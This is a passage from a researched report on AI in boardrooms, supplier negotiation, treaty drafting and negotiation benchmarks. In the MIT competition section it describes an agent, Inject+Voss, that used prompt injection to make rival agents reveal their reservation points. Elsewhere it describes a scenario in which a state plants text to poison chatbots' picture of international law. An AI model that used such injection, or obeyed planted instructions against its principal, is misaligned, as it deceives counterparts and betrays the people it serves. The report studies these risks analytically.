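SKAI's first board meeting shows how the choice of figure can affect a board's understanding. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), the official account, says SKAI reported that the fund's support for domestic producers had grown by 75 percent in a year. By the same account, spending rose from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge, but the number of producers with contracts fell from 516 to 497. A director who heard only the percentage would think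 the policy was reaching more firms. The account also gives the number of contracts in the earlier period as 414, fewer than the number of producers, which looks like a mistake.

Boards depended on other people's summaries long before AI. In *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, Jørgensen (2026) points out that directors work part-time and rely heavily on what executives show them. She argues that AI can reduce this reliance by letting directors analyse and question more for themselves. She works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, but the argument is reasonable. A director who can use AI to query 300 pages of board papers depends less on the two-page summary the chief executive approved.

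Executives and directors can also check an AI adviser against other good sources inside the company. A department that loses money because of a bad summary has every reason to complain, and it knows its own case best. The finance team has its own numbers, and a second AI system from another developer could summarise the same papers. These checks probably work well for ordinary mistakes about a case that some department cares about.

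Checking one adviser against another works much less well when the two are not really separate. If two independent advisers each miss a serious problem 10 percent of the time, both will miss it only 1 percent of the time. If they use the same model and the same data, both could miss it nearly 10 percent of the time, and their agreement would still be reassuring. Samruk-Kazyna is building something close to this. Its annual report, *Годовой Отчет за 2025 год*, describes plans for AI assistants in seven areas, including finance, procurement, risk and human resources, and for combining them into a single assistant, SKAI. A related system collects production figures from the companies the fund owns. A director who doubted SKAI's account of a project might ask the finance and risk departments and get two more answers that came from SKAI. IHC likewise says that Aiden works with both the board and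 the executives the board is supposed to oversee.

JPMorgan's rules create a similar problem for shareholder votes. Its investment staff may read research from outside firms when deciding how to vote on foreign companies, but for US companies they review only in-house research. They can still read a company's own filings, but they lose an outside opinion that might contradict Proxy IQ.

Checking also takes the time that the summary was meant to save. An executive might compromise by reading the full papers behind only a few summaries. If one summary in 20 is misleading, a check of ten has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one misleading summary, which the executive must then recognise. Many boards may not be able to recognise one. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covers about 600 directors of US public companies, found that boards were still developing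 the skills and information flows they need to oversee AI. Among directors who wanted to replace a colleague, 39 percent gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21 percent a year earlier.

Marketing will object if a summary for the board leaves out marketing's best argument, but perhaps nobody will notice if it leaves out a safety risk that falls between two departments. The board then won't know to ask about it.

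### Deals with suppliers

Few companies let AI decide anything in the boardroom, but some let it close small deals. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Walmart began using Pactum's system in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. Such contracts are part of what buyers call "tail spend", the many small purchases that together make up a minor part of a company's spending. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) lists other firms that sell similar services, including Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit, which handle procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers.

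A simplified example shows why a large buyer would want this. A retailer buys $100,000 of goods a year from a small supplier and pays 60 days after delivery. The retailer can borrow at 6 percent a year, but the supplier pays 12 percent. Paying after 10 days instead would cost the retailer about $822 a year in interest and save the supplier about $1,644. Any discount between those two amounts leaves both better off. At a discount of $1,200, the retailer gains about $378 and the supplier about $444.

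A human buyer could easily spend more than $378 worth of time finding this trade, but an AI delegate can look for it with every supplier. The retailer first writes a mandate that sets out what the delegate may trade, what each concession costs and the worst terms it may accept. The delegate contacts the supplier, finds out whether it wants to be paid earlier, and exchanges offers until they agree or one side gives up. Before anyone signs, the retailer can have software check the terms against its limits and pass unusual cases to a person. With 2,000 suppliers like this one, the retailer would gain about $756,000 a year.

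Liang and Xu say that working systems typically have approval rules, databases for verifying costs, procedures for passing a case to a person, and human sign-off. These checks matter because in Liang and Xu's experiments, which had none of them, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, though the strongest never did.

The delegate's authority comes from the mandate, which the retailer can tighten or withdraw at any time, and a supplier can always refuse an offer. Once both sides have signed, though, a manager who dislikes the deal will usually have to renegotiate it.

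The published figures on the Walmart system are weak evidence of how good its deals are. Pactum's own figure of 2,000 simultaneous negotiations only measures capacity. Walmart reportedly found that 75 percent of vendors preferred the chatbot, but suppliers that no human buyer had time for might prefer a chatbot to no negotiation. Neither figure compares the terms with those a person would have reached.

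An AI that makes many deals can multiply mistakes as easily as gains. Suppose the retailer in the example actually borrows at 10 percent, but somebody typed 6 into the mandate. Paying early then costs it $1,370 per supplier in return for a $1,200 discount, so it loses $170 on each deal and about $340,000 a year on 2,000 deals. A person approving each contract would probably miss the error, because every contract would follow the mandate exactly.

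## How do diplomats and treaty negotiators use AI?

Diplomats use AI mostly to prepare for talks, and they have been much more cautious than purchasing managers about letting it close deals. A retailer can usually replace a bad supply contract within a year or two, but a state may have to live with a bad treaty for decades.

Before negotiating a treaty, officials work out what their own government wants and what the others might accept. Delegations then present opening positions, often as draft text, and bargain over the wording, sometimes for years. The negotiating states settle the wording when they adopt a text, but adoption usually doesn't bind them yet. Each state then decides at home whether to ratify the treaty, and those that do must carry it out and check that the others are doing the same.

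| Stage | What AI can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Summarise documents and map other states' positions | Decide what the state wants |
| Opening positions | Draft text and arguments | Choose what to put forward |
| Bargaining over text | Transcribe, translate and track changes in positions | Make and accept offers |
| Adoption | Compare the final draft with the delegation's instructions | Agree to the text or vote on it |
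| Ratification | Explain the treaty to legislators, and help lobbyists on either side | Decide whether to be bound |
| Implementation | Analyse satellite images and compliance reports | Judge whether a state has broken the treaty, and respond |

Some of these uses are routine, while others are still prototypes or suggestions.

### Reading before the talks

Climate negotiations can involve more than 120 agenda items and over 100,000 pages of documents, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*. At two minutes a page, one delegate would need about 3,300 hours to read them all, well over a year of full-time work. Large delegations can divide the reading among their members, so small ones probably have more to gain from an AI system that summarises the documents.

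In July 2025, negotiators from nine African countries tried an AI assistant at the UN climate secretariat's campus in Bonn. It interviewed them, suggested questions and combined their answers to help the group find common ground. Afterwards, 91 percent said they had uncovered insights they would otherwise have missed, and coordination reportedly took 60 percent less time. These figures come from the people who run ComplexChaos, the start-up that co-led the project. They don't say how many negotiators answered, and it could be as few as 11.

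Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) reports that negotiations among 193 countries over UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI generated 55,000 comments. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at the UN agency, thinks AI could have helped map where each country stood. She was speaking at an event for MOVE 37, a project at Harvard's Belfer Center that is developing AI tools for diplomats. The project divides a negotiator's work into research, analysis, strategy and execution. Its planned tools include agents that search for information, dashboards that track each party's position, and "sandboxes" for trying out strategies.

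Charlie Posniak, a researcher on the project, warned that parties change their positions during talks and deliberately misrepresent them, and that success is hard to define when there are many parties. Misrepresentation is probably the worst problem for a dashboard. If a state insists for months that it will never accept inspections, the dashboard will show a firm refusal, even if the state plans to accept them in the final week in exchange for something else. A diplomat who has watched the same state do this before might expect it, and so might an AI system with good records of earlier talks.

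Foreign ministries around the world use AI for routine work such as writing speeches, according to Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*. The US State and Defense departments are experimenting with their own systems, and Britain is working on using AI to plan negotiation scenarios.

### Drafting a treaty

If Russia's negotiators have AI rework a draft in their favour, as Dmitriev suggests, the other side can ask a chatbot to do the same for them. Both delegations would then have better arguments, and perhaps drafts that are further apart.

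He also said that Russian models could help prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough", but ПРАЙМ does not report him naming any agreement he had worked on this way. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал linked his remarks to a peace deal with Ukraine, but that is only a reasonable guess. It is unclear which model he uses. The Russian news site АПН points out that he had recently described talking about Russia with Grok, an American chatbot. An envoy who typed a real negotiating position into a foreign company's chatbot could be giving that company something close to the worst terms Russia would accept.

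In 2025, the international lawyers Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis published a test of how well AI drafts treaties on two politically difficult subjects. They first asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for a treaty banning AI from nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders order the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France, Russia and China all had to be able to sign it.

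ChatGPT's draft defined the main terms and banned the use of AI to automate a launch decision. It also barred AI from the command infrastructure but allowed it to give human decision-makers analysis and advice. States could use AI for early warning only if they kept it separate from command and control. To check compliance, the draft proposed a UN mechanism, annual reports and inspections by independent experts. Deeks and Hollis found it a very credible first draft, with almost everything they would have expected.

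Deeks and Hollis then asked ChatGPT how an American diplomat could persuade China to join. It listed eight arguments, including that AI in these systems would make them more vulnerable to cyberattack, a major Chinese concern. When they asked how the United States could show that it would not cheat, ChatGPT suggested independent scrutiny, technical workshops and a domestic law that would make cheating harder for a president. Deeks and Hollis say they would not have thought of some of its ideas.

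The inspection clause takes a few seconds to write, but it would require a nuclear power to let independent foreign experts examine some of its most secret systems. Even then, the experts might struggle to prove that no AI was hidden in the software. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because neither can be sure the other will keep it, and better wording does little to solve it.

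For the second test, Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT to draft an extradition treaty between the United States and China, which have none. Most of the draft used standard terms from the 116 extradition treaties the United States has with other countries. But it also let a state refuse extradition on death penalty grounds, or if it had good reason to think the request was really meant to punish someone for their race, religion, nationality, gender or political opinion. Both clauses are unusual in American practice, but Deeks and Hollis thought they were very sensible for a treaty with China.

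When Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT why it had included the clause on persecution, it cited reports that China persecutes dissidents and religious minorities. That is a good reason to include the clause, but Deeks and Hollis note that the system may simply have reproduced a similar one from the UN's model extradition treaty. A diplomat who has to defend a clause in negotiations should find out where it came from, and a chatbot's explanation is not reliable evidence of its source.

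ChatGPT produced its first treaty drafts in about 15 seconds, while Deeks and Hollis would have needed at least several days. No Russian or Chinese lawyer judged the results, so the test is better evidence of whether AI can write a treaty that American experts respect than of whether the other side would sign it.

### Peace terms for Ukraine

The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has used AI to explore possible peace terms between Russia and Ukraine during their war. The lab, which has Pentagon funding, released an interactive program called Strategic Headwinds to help shape the negotiations. Michigan Public reports that the lab trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's position to look for areas of agreement.

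CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, which builds on an earlier series also called Strategic Headwinds, describes a slightly different method. The researchers gave commercially available language models two collections to search: the full text of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018, and 79 news articles about possible talks. For each question, software found the relevant passages and the model wrote an answer based on them. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, makes the model less likely to invent facts.

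The researchers asked their questions in a deliberate order. They first asked the model to identify what past agreements had in common, then to summarise the articles on Ukraine, then to list what might block a deal, and finally to propose three versions of a settlement.

| Draft | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Minimalist | A ceasefire and the withdrawal of Russian forces from Ukraine, without security guarantees or international monitoring |
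| Moderate | Also a buffer zone, monitoring and a non-aggression pact; Ukraine becomes neutral and recovers only some of its territory |
| Comprehensive | Also a mutual defence pact between Russia and Ukraine, Russian recognition of Ukraine's borders, and accountability for war crimes |

None of these drafts looks like one both governments would sign. Even the minimalist draft calls for Russia to withdraw its forces, and the comprehensive one would turn two enemies into military allies. CSIS acknowledges that the defence pact might not appeal to Ukraine or its supporters, and the researchers asked the model for an alternative. The treaties in the collection may be part of the reason. Most peace agreements since 1989 came out of civil wars, after which former enemies have to share a country, so plans for security cooperation make more sense there.

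The drafts can still help analysts think through alternatives, as CSIS intended. But a model would need to know each side's reservation point to find where the two win-sets overlap, and news articles mostly contain what governments say in public. CSIS notes that the model's findings largely matched academic research on how wars end, but this is weak support because the model had probably learned from much of the same research during training.

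### In the room and afterwards

AI has a smaller role once delegations sit down together. MOVE 37 proposes live transcription and translation, which would help a delegate follow a long session in a foreign language. Before adoption, a delegation could also have AI compare the final text with its instructions. This might help late at night, when a tired negotiator could miss a changed word. People still decide whether to accept the text, and they sign it.

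Companies can also use the lobbying tools described earlier during treaty ratification, since one that can send 20,000 emails to an air quality board can also send them to senators.

After ratifying a treaty, states need to know whether the others are complying. Michigan Public reports that researchers are testing AI for monitoring ceasefires, and that Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, expects it to help with satellite images and sanctions enforcement. A system might spot tanks in a buffer zone within minutes. Officials would still have to decide whether the tanks were there by mistake, whether to complain publicly, and whether the ceasefire was worth saving anyway.

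### Planting text to change the law

International law binds states through custom as well as treaties, and custom has no single official text. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. To establish that a customary rule exists, lawyers have to find out what many governments have done and said. This is slow, so a chatbot that could do it would be very attractive to a small legal department.

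Deeks and Hollis tested ChatGPT and Meta AI on customary international law. Both did well on broad questions, correctly answering that custom forbids torture but not the death penalty, and that it does not give states a territorial sea of 15 nautical miles. They did much worse when asked for evidence. ChatGPT listed Australia as having objected to Peru's claim to a 200-mile territorial sea, but the sources it cited only showed that Australia supported a 12-mile limit for itself. It also cited a single report, about the equality of gay and transgender people in Africa, for ten countries' views on when a state is responsible for groups it controls. Meta AI described a 1986 International Court of Justice case as a US Supreme Court case from 2001.

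Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But Deeks and Hollis describe four roles that AI may play in international law, and not all of them depend on mistakes. AI is a collaborator when it speeds up research and drafting, and a confounder when it points lawyers to sources that are wrong or don't exist. It is a creator when it offers a clause or an argument that lawyers would not have thought of. Deeks and Hollis worry most that AI may become a corruptor, changing what people believe the law is.

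This could happen without anyone intending it. People tend to trust a machine's answer, and the answer may depend more on how often a claim appears online than on who made it. For example, academics and campaign groups publish more about human rights law than governments do, although governments' views formally matter far more. A state could also exploit this by filling the internet with text that presents its preferred rule as settled law.

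Suppose a coastal state wants a 15-mile territorial sea. It pays for hundreds of articles saying that most countries already accept this limit, and chatbots begin to repeat the claim. When the state turns away a foreign ship at 14 miles, an official in the ship's home country asks a chatbot whether to protest, is told that the limit is widely accepted, and decides not to. If enough governments do the same, the claim becomes true, because customary international law depends partly on what states accept.

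Deeks and Hollis have no data showing that this happens, and their own test offers some reassurance, because ChatGPT rejected the 15-mile rule even though it could name several states that claim more than 12 miles. Planted text would probably work better on obscure questions, where a model has little else to learn from and a small ministry is least likely to have its own expert. When asked about poisoned data at the MOVE 37 event, Ramos recommended continually testing systems against known facts. A tool that searches only chosen documents, as the CSIS one does, is harder to poison from outside, but whoever chooses the documents can slant it.

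### Advice on real conflicts

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), an organisation in Spain that works on peace negotiations, has tested AI as an adviser, with poor results. In *AI on the Frontline* (2025), Freeman and Bussemaker gave six models three scenarios based on real conflicts in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two teams of five researchers scored each response on ten points of good practice, such as checking the context and disclosing risks. IFIT repeated the test a year later (*AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing*, 2026).

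| Model | Score in 2025, out of 100 | Score in 2026, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |

The average score rose from about 27 to 37, but no model reached the pass mark of 50. Under the scoring rules in IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025), which describes a follow-up test, a "yes" on any criterion earns 5 and a "strong yes" earns 10. A response that did each thing adequately and nothing very well would get exactly 50, so the pass mark is not especially high.

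In 2025 the models did badly partly because they answered immediately. They averaged 0.06 out of 10 for checking the user's goals and 0.18 for checking the context. A chatbot could give confident suggestions to someone trying to arrange a local ceasefire without asking which armed groups were nearby.

Better instructions help a lot. In a follow-up test using the Syria and Mexico scenarios, IFIT added a paragraph telling the models to apply basic practices of conflict resolution. IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI’s Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 17.3 points. ChatGPT reached 59.7 and DeepSeek 50.3, both passes. The gain is slightly overstated, because IFIT took the practices from its own scoring criteria and so told the models how they would be judged. The earlier scores also include Sudan, which the follow-up left out. Still, the models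 could evidently do much of what IFIT wanted when asked.

IFIT also recommends consulting several models. That makes sense when they disagree, but the models averaged 0.06 on checking the user's goals, so practically all of them must have failed in the same way. They do differ on other matters. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, compared the diplomatic preferences of eight models, and in what appears to be the same study, some chose force much more often than others.

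IFIT's scores measure whether advice follows good professional practice, not whether it leads to peace. A mediator with an hour left before the fighting resumes may prefer three concrete ideas to a list of questions. It would also help to know how experienced mediators would score replying to the same message. Mark Freeman, who runs IFIT and co-wrote the first study, favours quick, limited agreements early in a conflict and thinks AI could speed them up.

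### Relationships, silence and ambiguity

A common objection is that diplomacy depends on things AI cannot provide. Michigan Public reports that Stefan Heumann, a German expert on technology policy, says personal relationships between leaders can change the course of negotiations and that AI can't replicate them. Two negotiators who trust each other can informally discuss an idea that neither government has authorised, and both can later deny having done so. A minister can also stay silent on a proposal to keep it alive without accepting it.

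Sometimes a deal also needs unclear wording. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the UN Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text does not specify whether this means all of them, which helped the Council agree on it. An AI system asked to improve that sentence might well make it clearer and ruin the deal. Current models can describe this famous case and could preserve an ambiguity if instructed to, but they would have no record of two ministers agreeing the night before to leave a word out.

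The usual answer is that AI can help with preparation and leave the rest to people. *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), which grew out of a dialogue on mediation, describes many ways for AI to assist "human-led conflict resolution". The MOVE 37 speakers likewise agreed that AI should support negotiators without replacing them. This is convincing for the 100,000 pages of climate documents, since a delegate who spends less time reading has more time to talk to people.

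Preparation is hard to separate from relationships, because diplomats get to know each other partly by calling to ask what the other side wants. A delegate who can check a dashboard instead has less reason to call. Live transcription could save note-takers hours of work, but people may stop suggesting ideas they want to be able to deny if a machine is recording them. People also have to keep checking the system's work. Digital Watch reports that at the MOVE 37 event, Robyn Scott, whose company Apolitical trains public servants, warned about "sleeping at the wheel", where people trust a system too much once it is usually right.

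There seems to be no documented case of AI delegates negotiating a treaty. In all the projects described here, people make and accept the offers. Moore thinks AI systems might eventually start negotiations themselves and leave people to "hash out the final pieces". That could save a lot of time on routine text, but the order in which negotiators settle issues affects what they can still trade. Suppose two AI delegates in the earlier example of the tariff cut and the quota halved the quota first because it looked easy. The ministers would then have only the tariff cut left to negotiate and could no longer make the trade that gave each state 7 points.

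## How well do AI agents negotiate?

Language models reach agreement easily and, in simple deals, find most of the value available to share. They are much less reliable at using information about the other side to get better terms. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents bargain with each other, because researchers can run thousands of these negotiations cheaply and change one thing at a time.

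### A competition between instructions

In February 2025, Vaccaro and colleagues held an online competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so the agents differed only in their instructions. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Their final agents then negotiated with each other over the sale of a chair, which was mainly about price, and over a rental contract and a job offer, which each had several issues to trade. An early version of the paper covered 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations. The latest version covers 286 entrants and 182,812 negotiations, according to Liang and Xu.

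Vaccaro and colleagues scored agents on the value they created and claimed, how efficiently they negotiated, and how satisfied their counterparts said they were. Warm agents, which were friendly and showed that they understood the other side's needs, did better on all the main measures. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, whose author told it that only winning mattered. Other agents walked away from it so often that it claimed little value. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, did well by building rapport and then using what it had learned to get as much as it could.

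The early version of the paper also found that, among completed deals, warm agents claimed less and dominant agents claimed more. The two findings are compatible because an agent gains nothing from a negotiation that fails. In the earlier example of the machine, the buyer and seller have 40 to divide. An aggressive agent that takes 28 but reaches a deal only 60 percent of the time averages 16.8 per negotiation, while a friendlier one that takes 20 and reaches a deal 95 percent of the time averages 19.

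Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. For example, a small supplier that depends on one retailer may put up with a rude chatbot.

The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared before making any offers. Its author told it to reason step by step (chain-of-thought) and to hide this reasoning from the other agent. It worked out its goals, how much each issue mattered, when to walk away and what the other side probably wanted. Negotiation teachers have recommended this preparation for decades. People get tired or run out of time for it, but NegoMate did it before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. It came close to the top for value creation, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest satisfaction ratings in the competition.

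Another agent, Inject+Voss, was one of the best at claiming value, and it did so by tricking other agents with prompt injection, which means placing text in an AI system's input to make it act against its principal's instructions. Inject+Voss sent a message that looked like a system instruction and asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. It promised that the answers would "not be visible to me". An agent that complied revealed something close to its reservation point. If that agent later proposed terms that were worse for Inject+Voss than those it had listed, Inject+Voss used a line from the negotiation writer Chris Voss, asking how it was supposed to do that. Defences against prompt injection exist, but these agents had only the ones their designers had thought to write.

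Inject+Voss did not win overall, because the ranking also counted counterparts' satisfaction, on which it placed in the bottom 12 percent. In a real negotiation, the counterparts might never find out what it had done, and a principal who cared only about price might not mind that they were dissatisfied.

The finding about warmth is a correlation. Entrants chose their own instructions, and those who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. The satisfaction ratings also came from AI agents, so they may not predict whether people would do business with the same company again.

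### Bargaining with private information

GPT-4o-mini, the model behind every agent in the competition, was the least reliable of nine models that Liang and Xu tested in 2026. In their experiment, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds, and neither gets anything if they don't agree.

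The best order is 80 units if demand is high, which creates about $2,160 of expected profit to share, and 40 units if demand is low, which creates about $960. A buyer who expects high demand can pretend to expect low demand and pay less, but it then receives only 40 units and loses sales. If the two sides would split the profit evenly in either case, the buyer earns about $1,080 by being honest and about $720 by bluffing. If the seller would take 90 percent instead, the buyer earns about $216 by being honest and about $335 by bluffing. So this bluff makes sense only when the seller has a very strong bargaining position.

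The models bluffed, but least often when bluffing should have helped most. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each would lose with every round of delay. In theory, an impatient buyer, who loses a lot each round, has to accept poor terms and so has more reason to bluff. As expected, high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones far more often than the reverse, but they did so least when they were impatient.

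Even so, the agents agreed 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the possible gains before any penalty for delay. The strongest model from each company captured 98.9 percent on average. The agents took about three rounds, while theory predicts an average of 1.25. With the experiment's penalty for delay included, they lost about a third of the possible gains, mostly because of that penalty. The loss is less serious than it sounds because a round between AI agents takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the figure as a stress test.

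The loss-making contracts described earlier came mostly from two older models that do not reason before they answer. When GPT-4o-mini negotiated with a copy of itself, 36.2 percent of negotiations ended in a contract that lost one side money, despite instructions to refuse such contracts. For the seven reasoning models, the rate ranged from zero to about 3 percent. In most of the errors, the buyer overestimated what it would earn from uncertain sales. Some of the MIT competition's results may therefore reflect a weak model more than AI negotiation in general.

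Liang and Xu also had the strongest models from three companies bargain with each other, and these divided the gains very differently.

| Model | Average share of the gains as buyer | Average share of the gains as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 60% | 27% |

When Qwen3-Max negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got 91 percent. The same model keeps little as a seller, so the result could reflect skilled buying, weak selling or both, and a test that only pairs a model with itself cannot distinguish between them.

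Among one company's models, the stronger one did better as both buyer and seller. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which made $680 when it was the seller. General ability was a poorer guide to results across companies, since Qwen3-Max is a capable model but a weak seller.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Language models are fairly good at finding out the other side's priorities, but *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are much worse at using this knowledge.

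Cosentino and colleagues had two AI agents, a buyer and a seller, negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, model, warranty and interior. Each agent had its own random priorities. In some trials, one or both agents also received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 trials for each arrangement with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with another Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Scores run from 0, the point where an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

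| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Trials without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 is probably not due to chance. There is no sign that it helped the seller, whose fall of 0.044 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

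The model's written reasoning showed that informed agents understood the other side's priorities, which they named early and mostly correctly. They then moved their offers towards those priorities without asking for enough in return, as if State A in the earlier tariff example had learned how much State B wanted the quota and then given it away. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer's preference won in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return.

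The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. A person who knew this could gain by opening with an extreme number, without tricking the model into revealing anything.

One explanation is that training chatbots to be helpful makes them give people what they want. But the buyers in this experiment ran on the same model as the sellers and tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. Liang and Xu also doubt that such training explains their results, because it should push models from different companies in similar directions. Neither experiment identifies the cause.

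Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem by making the agents state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. Individual offers looked more sensible, but the agreements were no more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of trials without a deal rose from 13 to 20 percent. The agents could describe a trade, but their proposals did not build on earlier ones.

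### Compared with other software and with people

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with more conventional negotiating programs in a simulated freight market. Each shipper bargains over price with every carrier at the same time, and each side has six turns. Shippers prefer the lowest rate they agreed and carriers the highest. A matching procedure then pairs them using these preferences, so an agent can agree a price and still lose the business to a rival.

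The researchers built nine programs that negotiate without a language model, using fixed rules, search, mathematical optimization or machine learning. They also tested nine language models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Against the two strongest programs, the language models lost significantly in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none.

The task suits calculation more than skill with words, because the agents bargain only by offering, accepting or rejecting prices. One of the two programs, OPT2, fits a line to the other side's past offers to predict the next one. It then estimates how likely the other side is to accept each possible price and chooses the price with the best expected result. The other, ML2, learned to make offers by imitating OPT2. An agent also forfeits a negotiation if it makes an illegal offer, such as one that takes back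 an earlier concession, and the smaller models may have lost some deals this way.

A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 ended up with a partner only 2.5 percent of the time because its answers ran into a 90-second limit. The researchers ran it on a single workstation that was too small for it, so this failure reflects the equipment more than the model's bargaining ability. Llama 3.3, a model of similar size from Meta, made the highest average profit of any shipper, though its lead was not statistically significant. All nine models were small enough to try on one workstation, so the tournament is weak evidence about the leading models when the paper appeared in November 2026.

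Some of the conventional programs also failed badly. One had learned to negotiate with one opponent at a time, without rivals. When it acted as a carrier, it found a partner 62 percent of the time in a balanced market but only 16 percent of the time when shippers were scarce. Most tests of language models also use isolated pairs of negotiators, so they could miss a similar weakness.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) finds one such weakness in leading language models. When they sell to several buyers at once, they focus too much on the bids they already have instead of finding out what others would pay. In the machine example, a delegate that never asks the second buyer misses the better price that a rival offer brings. The paper's remedy is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model during training for good results.

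*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and custom statistical programs in the same multi-player games. People and language models achieved similar total gains. The statistical programs gained the most by making aggressive proposals, many of which the other players rejected.

*PieArena* uses scenarios adapted from MBA negotiation courses at an elite business school. Its first version reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or outperformed students who had taken such a course. But a classroom exercise gives both sides a clear brief and a fixed scoring sheet, and experienced negotiators might do better than students.

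### From talk to delivered trade

Most of these experiments stop when the two sides agree, but a trade agreement between states only starts to matter after that, when goods have to cross a border. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries and follows each deal from conversation to delivery over five years.

1. Once a year, the countries invite each other to talk, exchange offers in ordinary language, and sign or refuse.
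2. Software converts each signed deal into fixed terms, such as a tariff on a product or a share of a country's imports. It rejects terms that it cannot read or that are impossible.
3. Valid terms change the pattern of trade. If a country promises one supplier 30 percent of its imports of a product, its other suppliers share the remaining 70 percent.
4. Every quarter, the simulation checks what each exporter can produce. An exporter that has promised too much has to ration its customers.
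5. The deliveries affect each country's economy, which the researchers score on growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and supplies of critical goods.

A deal can go wrong at any of these steps. For example, a country that buys 100 tonnes of cobalt a quarter from one supplier might sign a deal to buy 30 of those tonnes from a new supplier instead. The new supplier has promised its customers 100 tonnes in total but can produce only 50, so if it treats them equally, the country gets 15 tonnes from it. With the 70 tonnes from the old supplier, the country receives 85 tonnes, 15 fewer than before it signed, but a test that counted agreements would score the deal as a success.

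In Kong and colleagues' experiments, a language model told to reason step by step reached agreement 75 percent of the time, but its economic score was only 57.1 out of 100. An agent called TACTIC scored 68.8. TACTIC adapts without any change to its underlying language model. After each round of deliveries, it records which deals produced results, updates a profile of each trading partner and writes itself a short lesson, such as choosing another partner or asking for less. It also checks that terms are feasible before signing.

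Over 20 consecutive episodes, TACTIC's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2. A version that could not carry lessons from one episode to the next reached 65.2. Comparing these two versions gives better evidence that learning from results helps than comparing TACTIC with the prompted model, because TACTIC has other advantages over that model.

Still, the same team designed the simulation, the scoring and the winning agent, and it built the agent to address the failures that the simulation tests for. Kong and colleagues say that the score is not an estimate of welfare or a guide to policy. TACTIC also practiced over twenty episodes of five years each, always with the same starting conditions, which is far more practice than any trade ministry could get.

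Agreement rates can mislead in ordinary bargaining too. A buyer who offers 99 for the machine will close almost every deal but gain only 1 each time. If there is no bargaining range, the right result is no deal. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents against a simulated opponent whose hidden position the researchers knew. The leading models all closed about as many deals as they could, so their agreement rates hardly differed, but they did differ in how much they gained, how well they judged the other side and how well they complied with the rules.

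### Diplomacy, the board game

The board game Diplomacy is the longest-running test of AI in something like international politics. Up to seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War, and the first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Players negotiate in private, then all submit their orders at once. Nothing forces them to keep their promises, so every alliance has a commitment problem.

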